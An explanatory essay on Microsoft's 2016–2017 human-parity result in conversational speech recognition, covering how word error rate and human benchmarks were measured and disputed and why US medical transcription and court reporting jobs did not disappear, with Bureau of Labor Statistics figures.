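# Why human parity on a speech benchmark did not displace transcription workers

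## Transcription work and how speech recognition is scored

Speech recognition software turns recorded or live speech into text. In October 2016 a team at Microsoft reported that its system had matched professional transcribers on a standard collection of telephone conversations. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo et al., 2016), as revised in February 2017, gives error rates of 5.8% for the system and 5.9% for the transcribers on one part of the test. Ten years later, people still transcribe speech for a living. In the United States, medical transcriptionists held about 42,000 jobs in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Medical Transcriptionists*), and court reporters and captioners held 17,700 in 2024 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners*).

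Some transcription work went to machines, and medical transcription has shrunk for decades. But the occupations still exist, partly because these workers do more than type and partly because of what an error rate measures.

### What transcription workers produce

A medical transcriptionist turns a doctor's dictation into a formal report, such as a patient history or a discharge summary, which goes back to the doctor for approval. For much of this work, software now prepares a first draft, and the transcriptionist listens to the recording and corrects it. Transcriptionists also spell out abbreviations and check the report for gaps and contradictions.

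Some of the mistakes transcriptionists find are the doctor's own. In a Norwegian study, *The Role of Medical Transcriptionists in Producing High-Quality Documentation* (2015), transcriptionists kept daily records of their corrections. They corrected about one dictation in three, and each made more than six corrections a day. *Error rates in physician dictation* (2014), a study led by the sociologist Gary David, found a similar rate. Its 79 transcriptionists went through 2,391 dictations in one working day and logged about 315 errors per thousand dictations. The most common critical errors were wrong patient names, drug names and dosages, according to a trade press article, *The Human Touch* (Roop, 2015). Nobody coded the errors a second time, and transcription companies cooperated in the research, so the exact rate deserves some caution. The kind of error matters more here than the rate,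 because if a doctor dictates the wrong dosage, a machine that transcribes every word perfectly will put the wrong dosage in the report.

Court reporters make the word-for-word record of trials, hearings and depositions (sworn testimony outside the courtroom) for judges, lawyers and the parties. Some use a stenotype, a keyboard on which combinations of keys produce whole words. Others repeat what they hear into a covered microphone, or run a digital recorder and take notes on who is speaking. They also note gestures, read testimony back on request, keep track of exhibits, and interrupt when they can't hear what someone said. O*NET OnLine's *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners*, a profile in a US database of occupations, rates the importance of each task out of 100. Asking speakers to clarify inaudible statements scores 99, proofreading for spelling scores 98, and swearing in witnesses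 scores 89.

The reporter's signature has legal weight too. The federal statute *28 USC 753*, which governs reporters in federal trial courts, permits sound recording as well as shorthand, but either way the reporter or another individual whom the court designates must certify the record. Courts presume the certified transcript correct unless someone shows otherwise, and no transcript counts as official unless it comes from certified records. The U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* also sets layout rules, requiring double spacing and fixing the column in which the words of each question and answer begin.

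Live captioners transcribe speech in real time for people who are deaf or hard of hearing. Broadcast captioners work on television programmes. Others caption college classes, meetings and doctors' appointments, a service called communication access real-time translation (CART).

Freelance transcribers work through companies such as Rev, which sells transcripts of interviews, podcasts, research recordings and legal proceedings. In 2026 Rev offers general transcribers $0.40 to $1.10 per minute of audio. Its advice to applicants lists speaker attribution, which means identifying who said each word, first among the things customers look for. Rev also expects transcribers to look up the spelling of names and technical terms. Freelancers who do legal work also edit drafts.

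### Word error rate

Researchers score speech recognition almost entirely on the words. To do so they need a reference transcript, a text of the recording that they take as correct. Scoring software lines up the machine's text with the reference and counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions (S), where the machine wrote a different word; deletions (D), where it left a word out; and insertions (I), where it added one. The word error rate divides the total by the number of words in the reference (N):

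WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a nurse says the ten words "um the patient did not take the tablets last night", and the machine writes "the patients did not take to the tablets last night".

| Reference | um | the | patient | did | not | take | – | the | tablets | last | night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | – | the | patients | did | not | take | to | the | tablets | last | night |
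| Error | D | | S | | | | I | | | | |

There is one error of each kind, so the rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. A lower rate is better. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions increase the numerator but not the denominator. A machine that got all ten words right and then added eleven more would score 110%.

Suppose two machines each make one mistake, one dropping "um" and the other dropping "not". Both score 10%, although the second transcript wrongly records that the patient took the tablets. McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, describe this equal weighting as a common criticism of the measure. Some scoring rules do not count missing hesitations such as "um" as errors. Microsoft used one such set in 2016, from NIST, the American standards agency, but those rules still count a missing "not" the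 same as a missing "the". In the Microsoft test, people and the machine most often left out small words such as "I", "it" and "and", and an average over some 21,000 words does not distinguish those omissions from one that reverses the meaning.

### Reference transcripts and normalisation

People write the reference transcripts, and even careful people disagree. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022) describes one way to resolve these disagreements. Three people transcribe each utterance independently. If at least two versions match, that version becomes the reference. If all three differ, a transcriber listens to the audio and either picks one of them or writes a fourth. Some mistakes still remain, so a measured error rate mixes the machine's errors with errors in the reference.

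Disagreement between human transcribers is large relative to the scores at issue. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019) compared two human transcripts of Switchboard, the collection of telephone calls behind the better-known part of Microsoft's test, and found that they differed in about 5% of words. One transcript was a correction of the other, so some of that 5% is error. But the paper also cites a study by the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes such recordings, in which very careful transcribers still differed by 4.1% to 4.5%, and quick ones by 9.6%. For the careful group, 95% of the discrepancies were "judgment calls" over contractions, stumbles, and fast or difficult speech. A transcriber might have to decide whether a caller said "I am" or "I'm", or how many times to write "I" when she said "I I I think".

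What counts as a correct transcript depends partly on the customer. A court wants the speaker's stumbles included, while many people who order a podcast transcript want them removed. McNamara and colleagues, who work at Rev, ordered two human transcripts of the same 16 hours of podcasts, one verbatim and one lightly edited for readability. They then scored a single set of machine transcripts, from OpenAI's commercial service, against both. The error rate was 11.21% against the verbatim reference and 9.62% against the edited one. When they accepted either wording wherever the references differed, the same machine transcripts had an error rate of 5.45%, about half the rate against the verbatim reference. That figure is somewhat generous, since it allows mixtures of the two references that neither transcriber wrote.

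Researchers try to remove such differences before scoring with text normalisation, a set of rules that rewrites both texts into a common form. A typical rule turns "gonna" into "going to", splits "I'm" into "I am" or deletes "um". The rules help only partly. On the podcasts, removing fillers, stutters and repetitions and standardising the spelling lowered the verbatim score from 11.21% to 9.23%.

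Scripts that standardize reference transcripts can also introduce errors. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) hired a linguist to check the Switchboard reference against the audio. Most of the linguist's corrections traced back to one script, which had expanded every contraction in the reference regardless of what the speaker said. With the corrected reference, the error rate of one IBM research system dropped from 4.39% to 2.72%.

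Normalisation can even change whether humans or machines score better. *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, 2021) rescored human and machine transcripts that Microsoft had supplied. It could not reproduce the scores that *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) reported for the same transcripts, probably because it normalised them differently. For instance, it counted a contraction as one word.

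| Recordings | Transcript | Stolcke and Droppo | Mansfield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (strangers) | Machine | 6.1% | 6.9% |
| Switchboard (strangers) | Human | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| CallHome (family and friends) | Machine | 13.6% | 12.9% |
| CallHome (family and friends) | Human | 13.3% | 14.0% |

On the calls between family and friends, people did better under one set of rules and the machine did better under the other. Mansfield and colleagues found no significant difference between human and machine in two of their three statistical tests, so neither lead means much.

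No set of rules avoids the problem entirely. *asr_eval* (2026) points out that a scorer that deletes all filler words cannot penalise a machine for inserting fillers nobody spoke, or for removing one that carried meaning. According to *ETC-Bench* (2026), the standard normaliser that comes with Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, is limited to English, and in languages where a word has several accepted spellings the error rate still counts the variants as mistakes. Stolcke and Droppo warn that transcribers who follow a shared rule for doubtful cases will agree more often without necessarily having understood the speech any better.

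### What human parity means

A machine reaches human parity when its average score on a named test equals the score of a chosen group of people on the same test. Changing any part of that definition, including the choice of people, can change the result. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM (2017) had three people transcribe the Switchboard recordings that Microsoft had used. Before a senior colleague checked their work, their word error rates were 5.3%, 5.7% and 6.1%. A machine with a rate of 5.8% would be more accurate than one of them and less accurate than the other two.

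People and a machine can also have the same average error rate but make different kinds of mistakes. Mansfield and colleagues found that people tended to miss words, while the machine tended to write wrong ones. On the family calls, the machine was 80% more likely than the transcribers to misrecognise a content word, such as a noun or a main verb. A reader may notice a missing word, but a wrong noun that fits the sentence is harder to spot.

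A speech recognition system can match humans on a test set, which is a fixed collection of audio, without matching them on the recordings transcription workers receive. Those recordings may be noisier, be more technical or include more speakers. In clinical work alone, *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review, lists word error rates of 7.4% for general dictation, about 25% in mental health settings, 71% for emergency department notes and up to 98% for nursing documentation. These figures come from separate studies, so the spread reflects differences between systems and scoring methods as well as between recordings, but it still gives little reason to assume that a score from one setting applies to another.

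Even if software transcribed the job's own audio as well as the worker does, that would not settle whether it could replace the worker. The software would also have to stop a mumbling witness or query a suspicious dosage, and someone would have to certify the record. But replacement does not always require equal quality. Faria and colleagues paid roughly 3 to 7 cents a minute for commercial speech recognition in early 2022, when human services cost between $0.79 and $2.75 a minute. A customer who only wants to search an old interview may accept the worse transcript at that price.

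Workers can lose a task to a machine without losing their jobs. Displacement here means a fall in the number of people paid to do a job because a machine does the work. Suppose forty transcriptionists who type all the reports for a group of hospitals switch to editing a machine's drafts, which takes half as long as typing from scratch. All forty have lost the task of typing. If the hospitals dictate as much as before, twenty people can do the work and twenty jobs are at risk, but if they dictate twice as much, all forty people are still needed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects something closer to the first outcome in medicine, with "more transcription by fewer workers", but expects courts to still need reporters to review and edit digitally produced text.

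One worker's experience is a weak guide to displacement. *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce* (Savage, 2026) describes an executive assistant at Vanderbilt University who kept her job after handing her meeting notes over to AI tools, and who now takes part in the meetings instead of typing. But the number of secretaries and administrative assistants in the United States fell from about 3.5 million in 2004 to 2.1 million in 2024, a decline that was well under way before she first used AI at work in 2022.

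## The Switchboard parity claim of 2016 and 2017

Microsoft tested its system on telephone calls that NIST had used for an evaluation in 2000. The test set has two parts, each with 20 conversations. In the Switchboard part, pairs of Americans who have just met discuss an assigned topic, such as sports or politics. This part lasts 2.1 hours and contains about 21,400 words. In the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, for 1.6 hours and about 21,600 words. Each end of the line is recorded on its own audio channel.

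Researchers long regarded conversational telephone calls as some of the hardest speech to recognise, because callers hesitate, correct themselves and run words together. A strong system in 1995 had a word error rate of 43% on Switchboard calls, and Cambridge University reached 19.3% in 2000, according to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015). IBM's system had reached 8.0% by 2015. Its researchers put the human error rate at about 4%, a figure others in the field cited widely.

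The 4% estimate of human word error had very little evidence behind it. Xiong and colleagues traced it to a 1997 article by R. P. Lippmann, who credited it to a "personal communication" and gave no data. If the estimate was correct, no system of 2016 was close to human accuracy. Microsoft's team therefore tested human transcribers on the same recordings as its machine.

### How Microsoft measured people

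Microsoft already sent recordings to a large commercial transcription company every week. One week the researchers added the test calls to the batch without comment, so the transcribers worked as they normally would. One person typed each recording from scratch, and a second listened and corrected the text. The researchers wanted the error rate of professionals doing everyday work, and two of them, Stolcke and Droppo, acknowledge that they were not looking for the best that people can do.

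The transcribers received the same audio as the machine, split into short sentences or fragments that each came from a single channel. Separating the two callers made the work easier, but it also removed the other half of the conversation, so a transcriber could hear a mumbled answer without the question that would help make sense of it. The missing context did not disadvantage Microsoft's 2016 software, which processed each fragment separately anyway.

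The fragments also helped the machine, because someone had already marked where each stretch of speech began and ended. Software has to work this out on an ordinary recording. Faria and colleagues tested commercial speech recognition services on whole Switchboard calls and then on the same calls already cut into fragments. With the fragments, Google's error rate fell from 6.42% to 5.09% and Amazon's from 5.01% to 4.29%. They tested 2022 services, so the effect on Microsoft's 2016 system may have been different, but both drops are several times larger than the gap between human and machine that Microsoft reported.

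One scoring step favoured the human transcribers. The team rewrote the vendor's transcripts to match the conventions of the reference transcript, and worked out the rules partly by trial and error. Stolcke and Droppo call this "cheating" on the transcribers' behalf.

Microsoft trained several recognisers on about 2,000 hours of telephone speech. Their individual error rates on Switchboard ranged from 6.4% to 7.7%, all worse than the transcribers' rate. The team reached parity only by combining the recognisers' outputs.

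| Recordings | Vendor's transcribers | Microsoft's machine | Difference in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (strangers) | 5.9% | 5.8% | about 21 |
| CallHome (family and friends) | 11.3% | 11.0% | about 65 |

The gap on Switchboard is 0.1 percentage points, or about 21 of the 21,400 words. Because the rates are rounded, the true gap could be anything from almost nothing to about 43 words. In the first version of the paper, from October 2016, both rates rounded to 5.9% and the machine was ahead by about a dozen errors. Stolcke and Droppo ran three statistical tests and found no significant difference between people and machine. The results therefore support a claim of equality, though the 2016 abstract goes a little further and has the system "edge past" the human benchmark.

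The human error rate was also nearly twice as high on CallHome as on Switchboard. Xiong and colleagues concluded that people should not quote just one figure for human performance on conversational speech.

### IBM's answer

Researchers at IBM thought a human error rate of 5.9% looked high, so they ran their own measurement and published it in March 2017 in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. IBM's transcription supplier, Appen, chose three transcribers for the quality of their past work and taught them the conventions of the Linguistic Data Consortium. Each transcribed the whole test set independently, listening to the audio three or four times. This took 12 to 14 hours per hour of audio. A fourth, senior transcriber then spent up to two more hours per hour of audio checking each version.

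| Transcriber | Switchboard, before check | Switchboard, after check | CallHome, before check | CallHome, after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 5.6% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 7.6% |

IBM took the most accurate checked transcripts as its human benchmark, with error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Its new system scored 5.5% and 10.3%. The 5.5% was a record, but the researchers said that neither they nor Microsoft had reached human parity. They thought parity was attainable on Switchboard but called it "a distant dream" on CallHome. In its press release about the record, IBM (2017) used the softer phrase "ever closer to human parity".

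Stolcke and Droppo point out that IBM picked its best transcriber after seeing the scores. That choice affects the comparison on Switchboard, where the three checked transcripts have an average error rate of 5.3% and IBM's machine was slightly more accurate than transcriber 1. All three transcribers were more accurate than both machines on CallHome, so the choice doesn't change the result there. Even the least accurate of the three had an error rate of 8.7% before anyone checked the work, well below the 11.0% of Microsoft's machine and the 10.3% of IBM's.

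Microsoft's vendor had an error rate of 11.3% on the same CallHome recordings, and most of the difference came from missing words. The vendor's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber left them out 20 and 18 times. Omissions made up 6.5 points of the vendor's 11.3%. If the vendor's transcribers had omitted only as many words as Microsoft's machine did, and made no other new mistakes, their error rate would have been about 8.1%. This estimate is optimistic because people who fill in words they can barely hear will sometimes get them wrong. Still, it suggests that the machine matched the transcribers on CallHome largely because they skipped so many words.

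Xiong and colleagues suggest that transcribers may prefer to leave out a word they are unsure of, or that they have to work fast. IBM's transcribers had more time and could hear the whole conversation, which would help with unfamiliar names and speaking styles. The two experiments differed in effort, instructions, context and selection of staff, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

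### Microsoft's 5.1% and the range of human scores

In August 2017 Microsoft matched IBM's figure for human error on Switchboard. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) reported an error rate of 5.1% in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*. They had enlarged the system's vocabulary from 30,500 words to 165,000 and added a component that used everything both callers had said so far to predict the next words. That component gave the system some of the context that the vendor's transcribers had lacked.

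Microsoft's 2017 paper did not report a score for CallHome, where IBM's transcribers had been furthest ahead, and left that evaluation to future work. Its result therefore answered only half of IBM's objection.

By then Microsoft's researchers had concluded that human accuracy varies with effort. Stolcke and Droppo describe the human benchmark as "a moving target". Hiring more transcribers, or letting them confer over doubtful passages, would probably lower the error rate further, and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

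The right figure for comparison depends on the job. Few people who want a podcast transcript will pay for 14 hours of labour per hour of audio, so the vendor's routine work is the fairer standard for that market, although its transcribers do not normally work from fragments of one side of a conversation. Courts and hospitals have more reason to pay for checking, so IBM's figure is closer to the right standard for them. Neither experiment tested court reporters or medical transcriptionists, or used recordings from their work.

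### Familiar speakers and a familiar test

IBM's researchers also objected that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard part of the test appear in the training data, the transcribed recordings from which speech recognition systems learn. Some appear in as many as eight other conversations. A system can learn how a particular person pronounces words, so its score on that person is a weaker guide to how it would do with a stranger. Stolcke and Droppo suspect that the overlap was an oversight when the test set was put together.

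They also checked whether familiarity with the speakers had mattered. Microsoft's machine had an average error rate of 5.9% on the 36 familiar speakers and 7.5% on the other four. The human transcribers, who had never studied these speakers, showed almost the same gap, with 6.0% and 7.7%, so the four unfamiliar speakers were apparently just harder to transcribe. This is good evidence against a large effect, but four people are too few to rule out a modest one.

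Like overlap, tuning a speech recognition system on a well-known test set can make it look more accurate than it is. Developers adjust many settings, such as how heavily the system weighs the sound of a word against the likelihood of the sentence. They are supposed to do this on separate recordings. If they choose the settings that give the lowest error rate on the test itself, part of the score will not carry over to new audio.

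In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, IBM's Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) reported an error rate of 4.3% on Switchboard, clearly below the human rate of 5.1%. They attributed the lead to the overlap in speakers, to having tuned settings on the test set, and possibly to IBM having overestimated human error. Their admission about tuning applies to IBM's 2021 system, whereas Microsoft tuned its systems on calls from a 2002 evaluation.

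Knowledge of the test set influenced Microsoft's 2017 system. When the researchers compared human and machine errors on the test calls, they noticed that the system often wrote "uh-huh" where the caller had said "uh". They added a correction and used the 2002 calls to set its strength. The correction lowered the error rate on the test set from 5.2% to 5.1% but left the rate on the 2002 calls at 7.2%. This small reduction was enough to match IBM's human error rate.

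Results on other telephone calls give a better idea of how much the Switchboard test favoured machines. In 2017 the IBM team also reported scores on several test sets that researchers had hardly used for a decade, partly to address the concern that the field had tested too often on the same calls. Tüske and colleagues give human error rates for three of these sets and credit those rates to IBM's 2017 study.

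| Test set | People | IBM's machine, 2017 | IBM's machine, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2000 | 5.1% | 5.5% | 4.3% |
| CallHome, 2000 | 6.8% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| NIST calls, 2002 | 6.0% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| NIST calls, 2003 | 4.5% | 8.0% | 7.2% and 5.9% (two parts) |
| NIST calls, 2004 | 4.7% | 7.7% | 5.2% |

In 2017 IBM's system was 0.4 points behind people on the Switchboard test and 2.3 to 3.5 points behind on the calls from 2002 to 2004. People found the 2003 and 2004 calls slightly easier than Switchboard, yet the system did worse on them, so the difficulty of the recordings cannot explain the gap. By 2021 the system had overtaken people on Switchboard and matched them on CallHome, the two parts of the test set on which IBM had tuned it, but it was still behind on the other three.

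The table does not separate the effects of familiar speakers and tuning, and it covers only IBM's systems. Microsoft published no human score for its 2002 calls, but its 2017 system had an error rate two points higher on those calls than on the Switchboard test, even though Microsoft could tune it on them. That result fits the pattern in the table.

### Similar scores, different mistakes

Stolcke and Droppo also compared individual mistakes by the machine and the transcribers and found many similarities. Callers who were hard for the transcribers tended to be hard for the machine too, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. The machine did very badly on two CallHome speakers, with error rates of 37.5% and 64.7%. Both were second voices on one end of the line, and the software assumed that each channel carried only one speaker.

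The transcribers and the machine also most often got the same short words wrong. The exception was that the machine confused "uh" with "uh-huh" 29 times on Switchboard, while the transcribers did so 4 times. This mistake accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points of the machine's error rate, but the two sounds have opposite uses in conversation. A speaker says "uh" to keep the floor, and a listener says "uh-huh" to tell the other person to go on. In sworn testimony, confusing them could make a hesitation read as a yes.

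The researchers then ran a guessing game at a speech technology conference in New Orleans in 2017. Visitors saw the reference transcript of an utterance next to the human and machine versions, and guessed which of the two a person had written. They were right in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53%, which is not significantly better than chance. Most of the players had some background in speech processing, but technical problems kept them from hearing the audio, so they could judge only how plausible a mistake looked in writing. If they had heard the audio, they might have found some mistakes much less excusable than others.

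Mansfield and colleagues examined the same transcripts in 2021 and agreed that the average scores were close. Only one of their tests showed a significant difference: the machine did better than the humans on more utterances than the reverse. But they did not think the lists of common errors proved much. "I" and "and" are among the most common words in English, so they will top almost any list of mistakes, and some entries on the lists had occurred only four times.

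When they adjusted for how often each kind of word occurs, clear differences appeared. The machine left out 31% fewer words than people on Switchboard and 49% fewer on CallHome. It substituted wrong words more often on both, and on CallHome it also inserted more. The contrast was especially large for content words on the family calls, where the machine was about three times as likely as the transcribers to insert one that nobody had said. Xiong and colleagues had published a similar breakdown for CallHome in 2016:

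| Type of error on CallHome | Vendor's transcribers | Microsoft's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted words | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| Omitted words | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| Inserted words | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Wrong and extra words together came to 4.8% for the people and 7.9% for the machine, although their total error rates were nearly equal. Anyone who minds a false word more than a missing one would have preferred the human transcripts.

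Mansfield and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because engineers adjust a recogniser to get the lowest total error rate, which pushes it towards a balance of omissions and insertions, while a transcriber who cannot make out a word may leave it out. The words transcribers skipped often mattered little to a reader. Transcribers missed 8% of conversational words, such as "uh-huh" and "well", on Switchboard and more than 13% on CallHome.

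The machine's wrong words also tended to fit the context. The researchers used a language model, a program that estimates how likely each word is given the words around it, to compare the machine's and the transcribers' wrong words with what the callers had said. The wrong words were more predictable than the originals, and the gap was larger for the machine. That may be partly because the language model resembled a component of Microsoft's recogniser. But if the finding holds, such errors will be hard to catch when editing a machine's draft.

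Later figures from paid services confirm that human transcribers tend to leave words out. In 2022, Faria and colleagues bought transcripts of the Switchboard calls from four human transcription services. Error rates ranged from 4.3% to 13.0%, but 97.2% to 97.5% of the words each service wrote were correct, so the services differed mainly in how much they left out. The two with the highest error rates did not label speakers, which made scoring harder where callers talked over each other.

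### What Microsoft claimed and what followed from it

Microsoft announced in October 2016 that its software could recognise conversational speech "as well as a person does". The company explained, under the heading "Parity, not perfection", that the error rate was what one would expect from a person hearing the same conversation. However, the vendor's transcribers had heard only pieces of one side of a conversation at a time. The company's broad wording therefore went beyond its own experiment even before the press reported it.

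The press went further. The Next Web's headline, *Microsoft's speech recognition is now just as accurate as humans* (2016), did not mention the test set. SiliconANGLE wrote in *Microsoft says its speech recognition AI is a match for any human* (2016) that the news "could be the death knell for stenographers everywhere".

Microsoft's researchers were more careful about what remained unsolved. In the October announcement, Geoffrey Zweig, who managed the speech group, said they were still working on recognition in noisy places, such as a party or a motorway. The company also listed telling speakers apart and coping with voices of every age and accent as remaining problems. When Microsoft announced the 5.1% result in August 2017, it still listed accented speech and "achieving human levels of recognition in noisy environments with distant microphones" as unsolved. Microsoft's project page, *Human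 Parity in Speech Recognition*, describes Switchboard as clear speech between strangers and multi-speaker meetings as a harder goal.

Ian Beaver (2022), in *Is AI at human parity yet?*, notes that the speech group openly told audiences that parity on one benchmark did not mean parity everywhere. He still calls the marketed claim "an uncashed check" for many users, who saw a general promise but got transcripts ranging from very good to unusable.

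For calls between strangers, later evidence supports the claim of parity with ordinary commercial transcription. Using corrected reference transcripts, Faria and colleagues measured error rates of 4.3% and 4.8% for the two human services that labelled speakers. Microsoft's commercial recogniser scored 4.5% on the same calls, without having the audio cut into segments for it, and IBM's 2021 research system scored 2.3%. The linguist who corrected the references could consult the human transcripts but not the machine ones, so any resulting bias should have favoured the human services. IBM's lead still came partly from tuning and familiar speakers. Microsoft's product is the more useful comparison for a customer, and by 2022 it was about as accurate on these calls as services that charged many times its price.

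The parity claim is much weaker for calls between family and friends. Microsoft's system matched transcribers who worked at production speed without hearing the other side of the call, and who left out about one word in fifteen. Every transcriber in IBM's study did considerably better than either company's system.

The experiment had little to do with stenographers. Court reporters must track who is speaking, but Microsoft's software did not have to, because each fragment came from a channel that already identified the caller. The researchers also did not measure costs or ask whether people who needed transcripts would accept them from a machine.

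## Transcription jobs before and after the claim

Court reporters and captioners still held 17,700 jobs in the United States eight years after SiliconANGLE wrote of a death knell for stenographers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects them to hold the same number in 2034. Medical transcription did shrink, from 97,260 employees in 1999 to 41,550 in May 2025. But about three-quarters of that loss came before May 2017, only seven months after Microsoft announced its research result in October 2016, so the result can't have caused most of the decline.

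### Medical transcriptionists since 1999

Older counts of medical transcriptionists are hard to use because the government's 1980 list of occupations grouped them with court reporters and stenographers. Medical transcriptionists later received their own code, according to *U.S. Department of Labor Classification for Medical Transcriptionists*, a page from AHDI, the profession's association.

The Bureau's survey of employers counts only employees, while the totals in its careers handbook also include self-employed people. So a comparison that starts with one series and ends with the other can mislead.

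The employer survey allows the cleaner comparison. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 97,260 medical transcriptionists in 1999, 86,200 in May 2008 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2008*), 76,570 in May 2011 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*), 55,880 in May 2017, and 41,550 in May 2025 (*Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026).

| Period | Employees lost | Average fall per year |
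|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2008 | 11,060 | 1.3% |
| 2008 to 2011 | 9,630 | 3.9% |
| 2011 to 2017 | 20,690 | 5.1% |
| 2017 to 2025 | 14,330 | 3.6% |

The decline in transcription jobs was slow until 2008, fastest between 2011 and 2017, and slower again after that. The average fall was 3.0% a year before May 2017 and 3.6% afterwards, but the earlier average includes the slow years before 2008, so the difference doesn't show that the decline sped up after the parity claim.

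The totals that include self-employed people fell even faster before the claim. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the total at 95,100 in 2010. CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Medical Transcriptionists*, which reproduces the Bureau's handbook text, gives 57,400 for 2016, and *Medical Transcription — Is It Dead Yet?* (Clay, 2019) quotes the same number from the Bureau. By 2025 the total was 42,000. It therefore fell by an average of about 8% a year from 2010 to 2016 and 3.4% a year from 2016 to 2025.

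Self-employment probably explains why the first of those rates is so high. The 2010 total was about 18,500 higher than the employee count for May 2011. In 2016 only 5% of medical transcriptionists, about 2,900 people, were self-employed. It is unclear from the figures whether the missing contractors lost their work, took staff jobs or dropped out of the estimate for a technical reason. Mixing the two series makes the decline look steady, because the fall from the 1999 employee count to the 2016 total is 3.1% a year, close to the later 3.4%.

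The estimate for any single year deserves little weight. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated 48,680 employees in May 2022, and its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* gives 52,420 a year later. Sampling error alone could account for that rise. Each estimate also pools several rounds of the survey, so a sudden change in hiring would take time to appear in full. The May 2025 estimate, for example, uses answers that employers gave between November 2022 and May 2025.

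Still, a newer cause may have contributed to the recent decline. Employment fell by about 2.7% a year between 2017 and 2022 and by about 5.1% a year between 2022 and 2025. Measured from 2023, when the estimate was higher, the fall was 11% a year. One possible cause is the ambient scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. If so, the recent job losses came from products that hospitals and clinics bought in the 2020s and had little to do with a benchmark score on telephone calls from 2000.

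### Hospitals lost most of the jobs

The survey also shows that business support firms, a category that includes transcription companies, added medical transcriptionists while hospitals shed nearly all of theirs.

| Employer | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General hospitals | 36,110 | 29,200 | 13,460 | 4,980 |
| Physicians' offices | 23,960 | 20,720 | 13,210 | 18,360 |
| Business support firms | 13,380 | 14,840 | 15,520 | 16,200 |

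Between 2008 and 2023 general hospitals cut 31,130 transcriptionists, while the occupation as a whole lost 33,780. Hospitals had been closing their own transcription departments and hiring contractors, and Clay expected this to continue. Yet business support firms gained only 2,820 employees, less than a tenth of what the hospitals lost. If contractors took over most of the hospitals' dictation, they did it with far fewer American employees or sent it abroad.

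Contractors also pay less. Transcriptionists at business support firms earned an average of $14.99 an hour in 2008 and $15.01 in 2023, before adjusting for inflation. Over the same years the hospital average rose from $16.29 to $22.78. Some of the hospital increase may reflect who stayed, since a department that shrinks by 86% may keep its most experienced people.

Medical transcriptionists' pay has fallen relative to that of other American workers. Their median annual pay was $32,900 in 2010, 97% of the median for all workers. By 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put their median at $40,410, or 79% of the figure for all workers. A headcount doesn't measure this loss because it still includes workers who keep their jobs at a lower relative wage.

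### What else reduced the work

Speech recognition was already changing medical transcription fifteen years before the parity claim. In 2001 the Bureau of Labor Statistics described software that turned dictation into draft reports, mostly in specialties with repetitive vocabulary such as radiology and pathology. By 2012, according to the Bureau, software prepared the first draft of many medical documents, which made each transcriptionist "far more productive". Employment fell most steeply around this time. This suggests hospitals adopted the software before it could match a professional, since a draft with errors could still save labour if correcting it took less time than typing the report.

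Offshoring removed American transcription jobs without automating the work. Some healthcare providers hired transcription services abroad to cut costs, although the Bureau expected in 2012 that worries about patient confidentiality would keep some of the work in the United States. It did not estimate how many jobs had moved abroad.

In 2001 the Bureau expected the need for electronic documents to sustain demand for transcriptionists, who produced them. The handbook text for 2016 that CareerPlanner reproduces describes the opposite effect. Electronic health records and speech recognition often let physicians create some of the documentation themselves on the spot, which reduces the need for transcriptionists. If a doctor types a note, the transcriptionist's work has moved to a better-paid person. A machine has taken over that work only if software writes most of the note.

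Meanwhile, demand for medical care grew. An ageing population needs more tests and procedures, and the Bureau cited this in successive editions as a reason to expect more transcription. The number of jobs would probably have fallen further if the volume of medical care had stayed at its 1999 level.

### The labour arithmetic

A simple formula shows how these causes combine:

workers needed = hours of audio × hours of work per audio hour ÷ hours worked per person

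Suppose a hospital group's doctors dictate 10,000 hours of audio a year. Typing an hour of audio takes four hours of work, and each transcriptionist works 1,600 hours a year, so the group needs 10,000 × 4 ÷ 1,600 = 25 transcriptionists. If machine drafts cut the work to two hours per audio hour, it needs 12.5. If its doctors then dictate twice as much, it needs 20,000 × 2 ÷ 1,600 = 25 again, and someone looking only at headcount would miss both changes.

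Four hours is only an example, and the time depends on the standard of the transcript. In 2017, IBM's transcribers spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of telephone calls, before the final check. A customer who requires that level of care supports more transcription jobs than one who accepts a quick correction.

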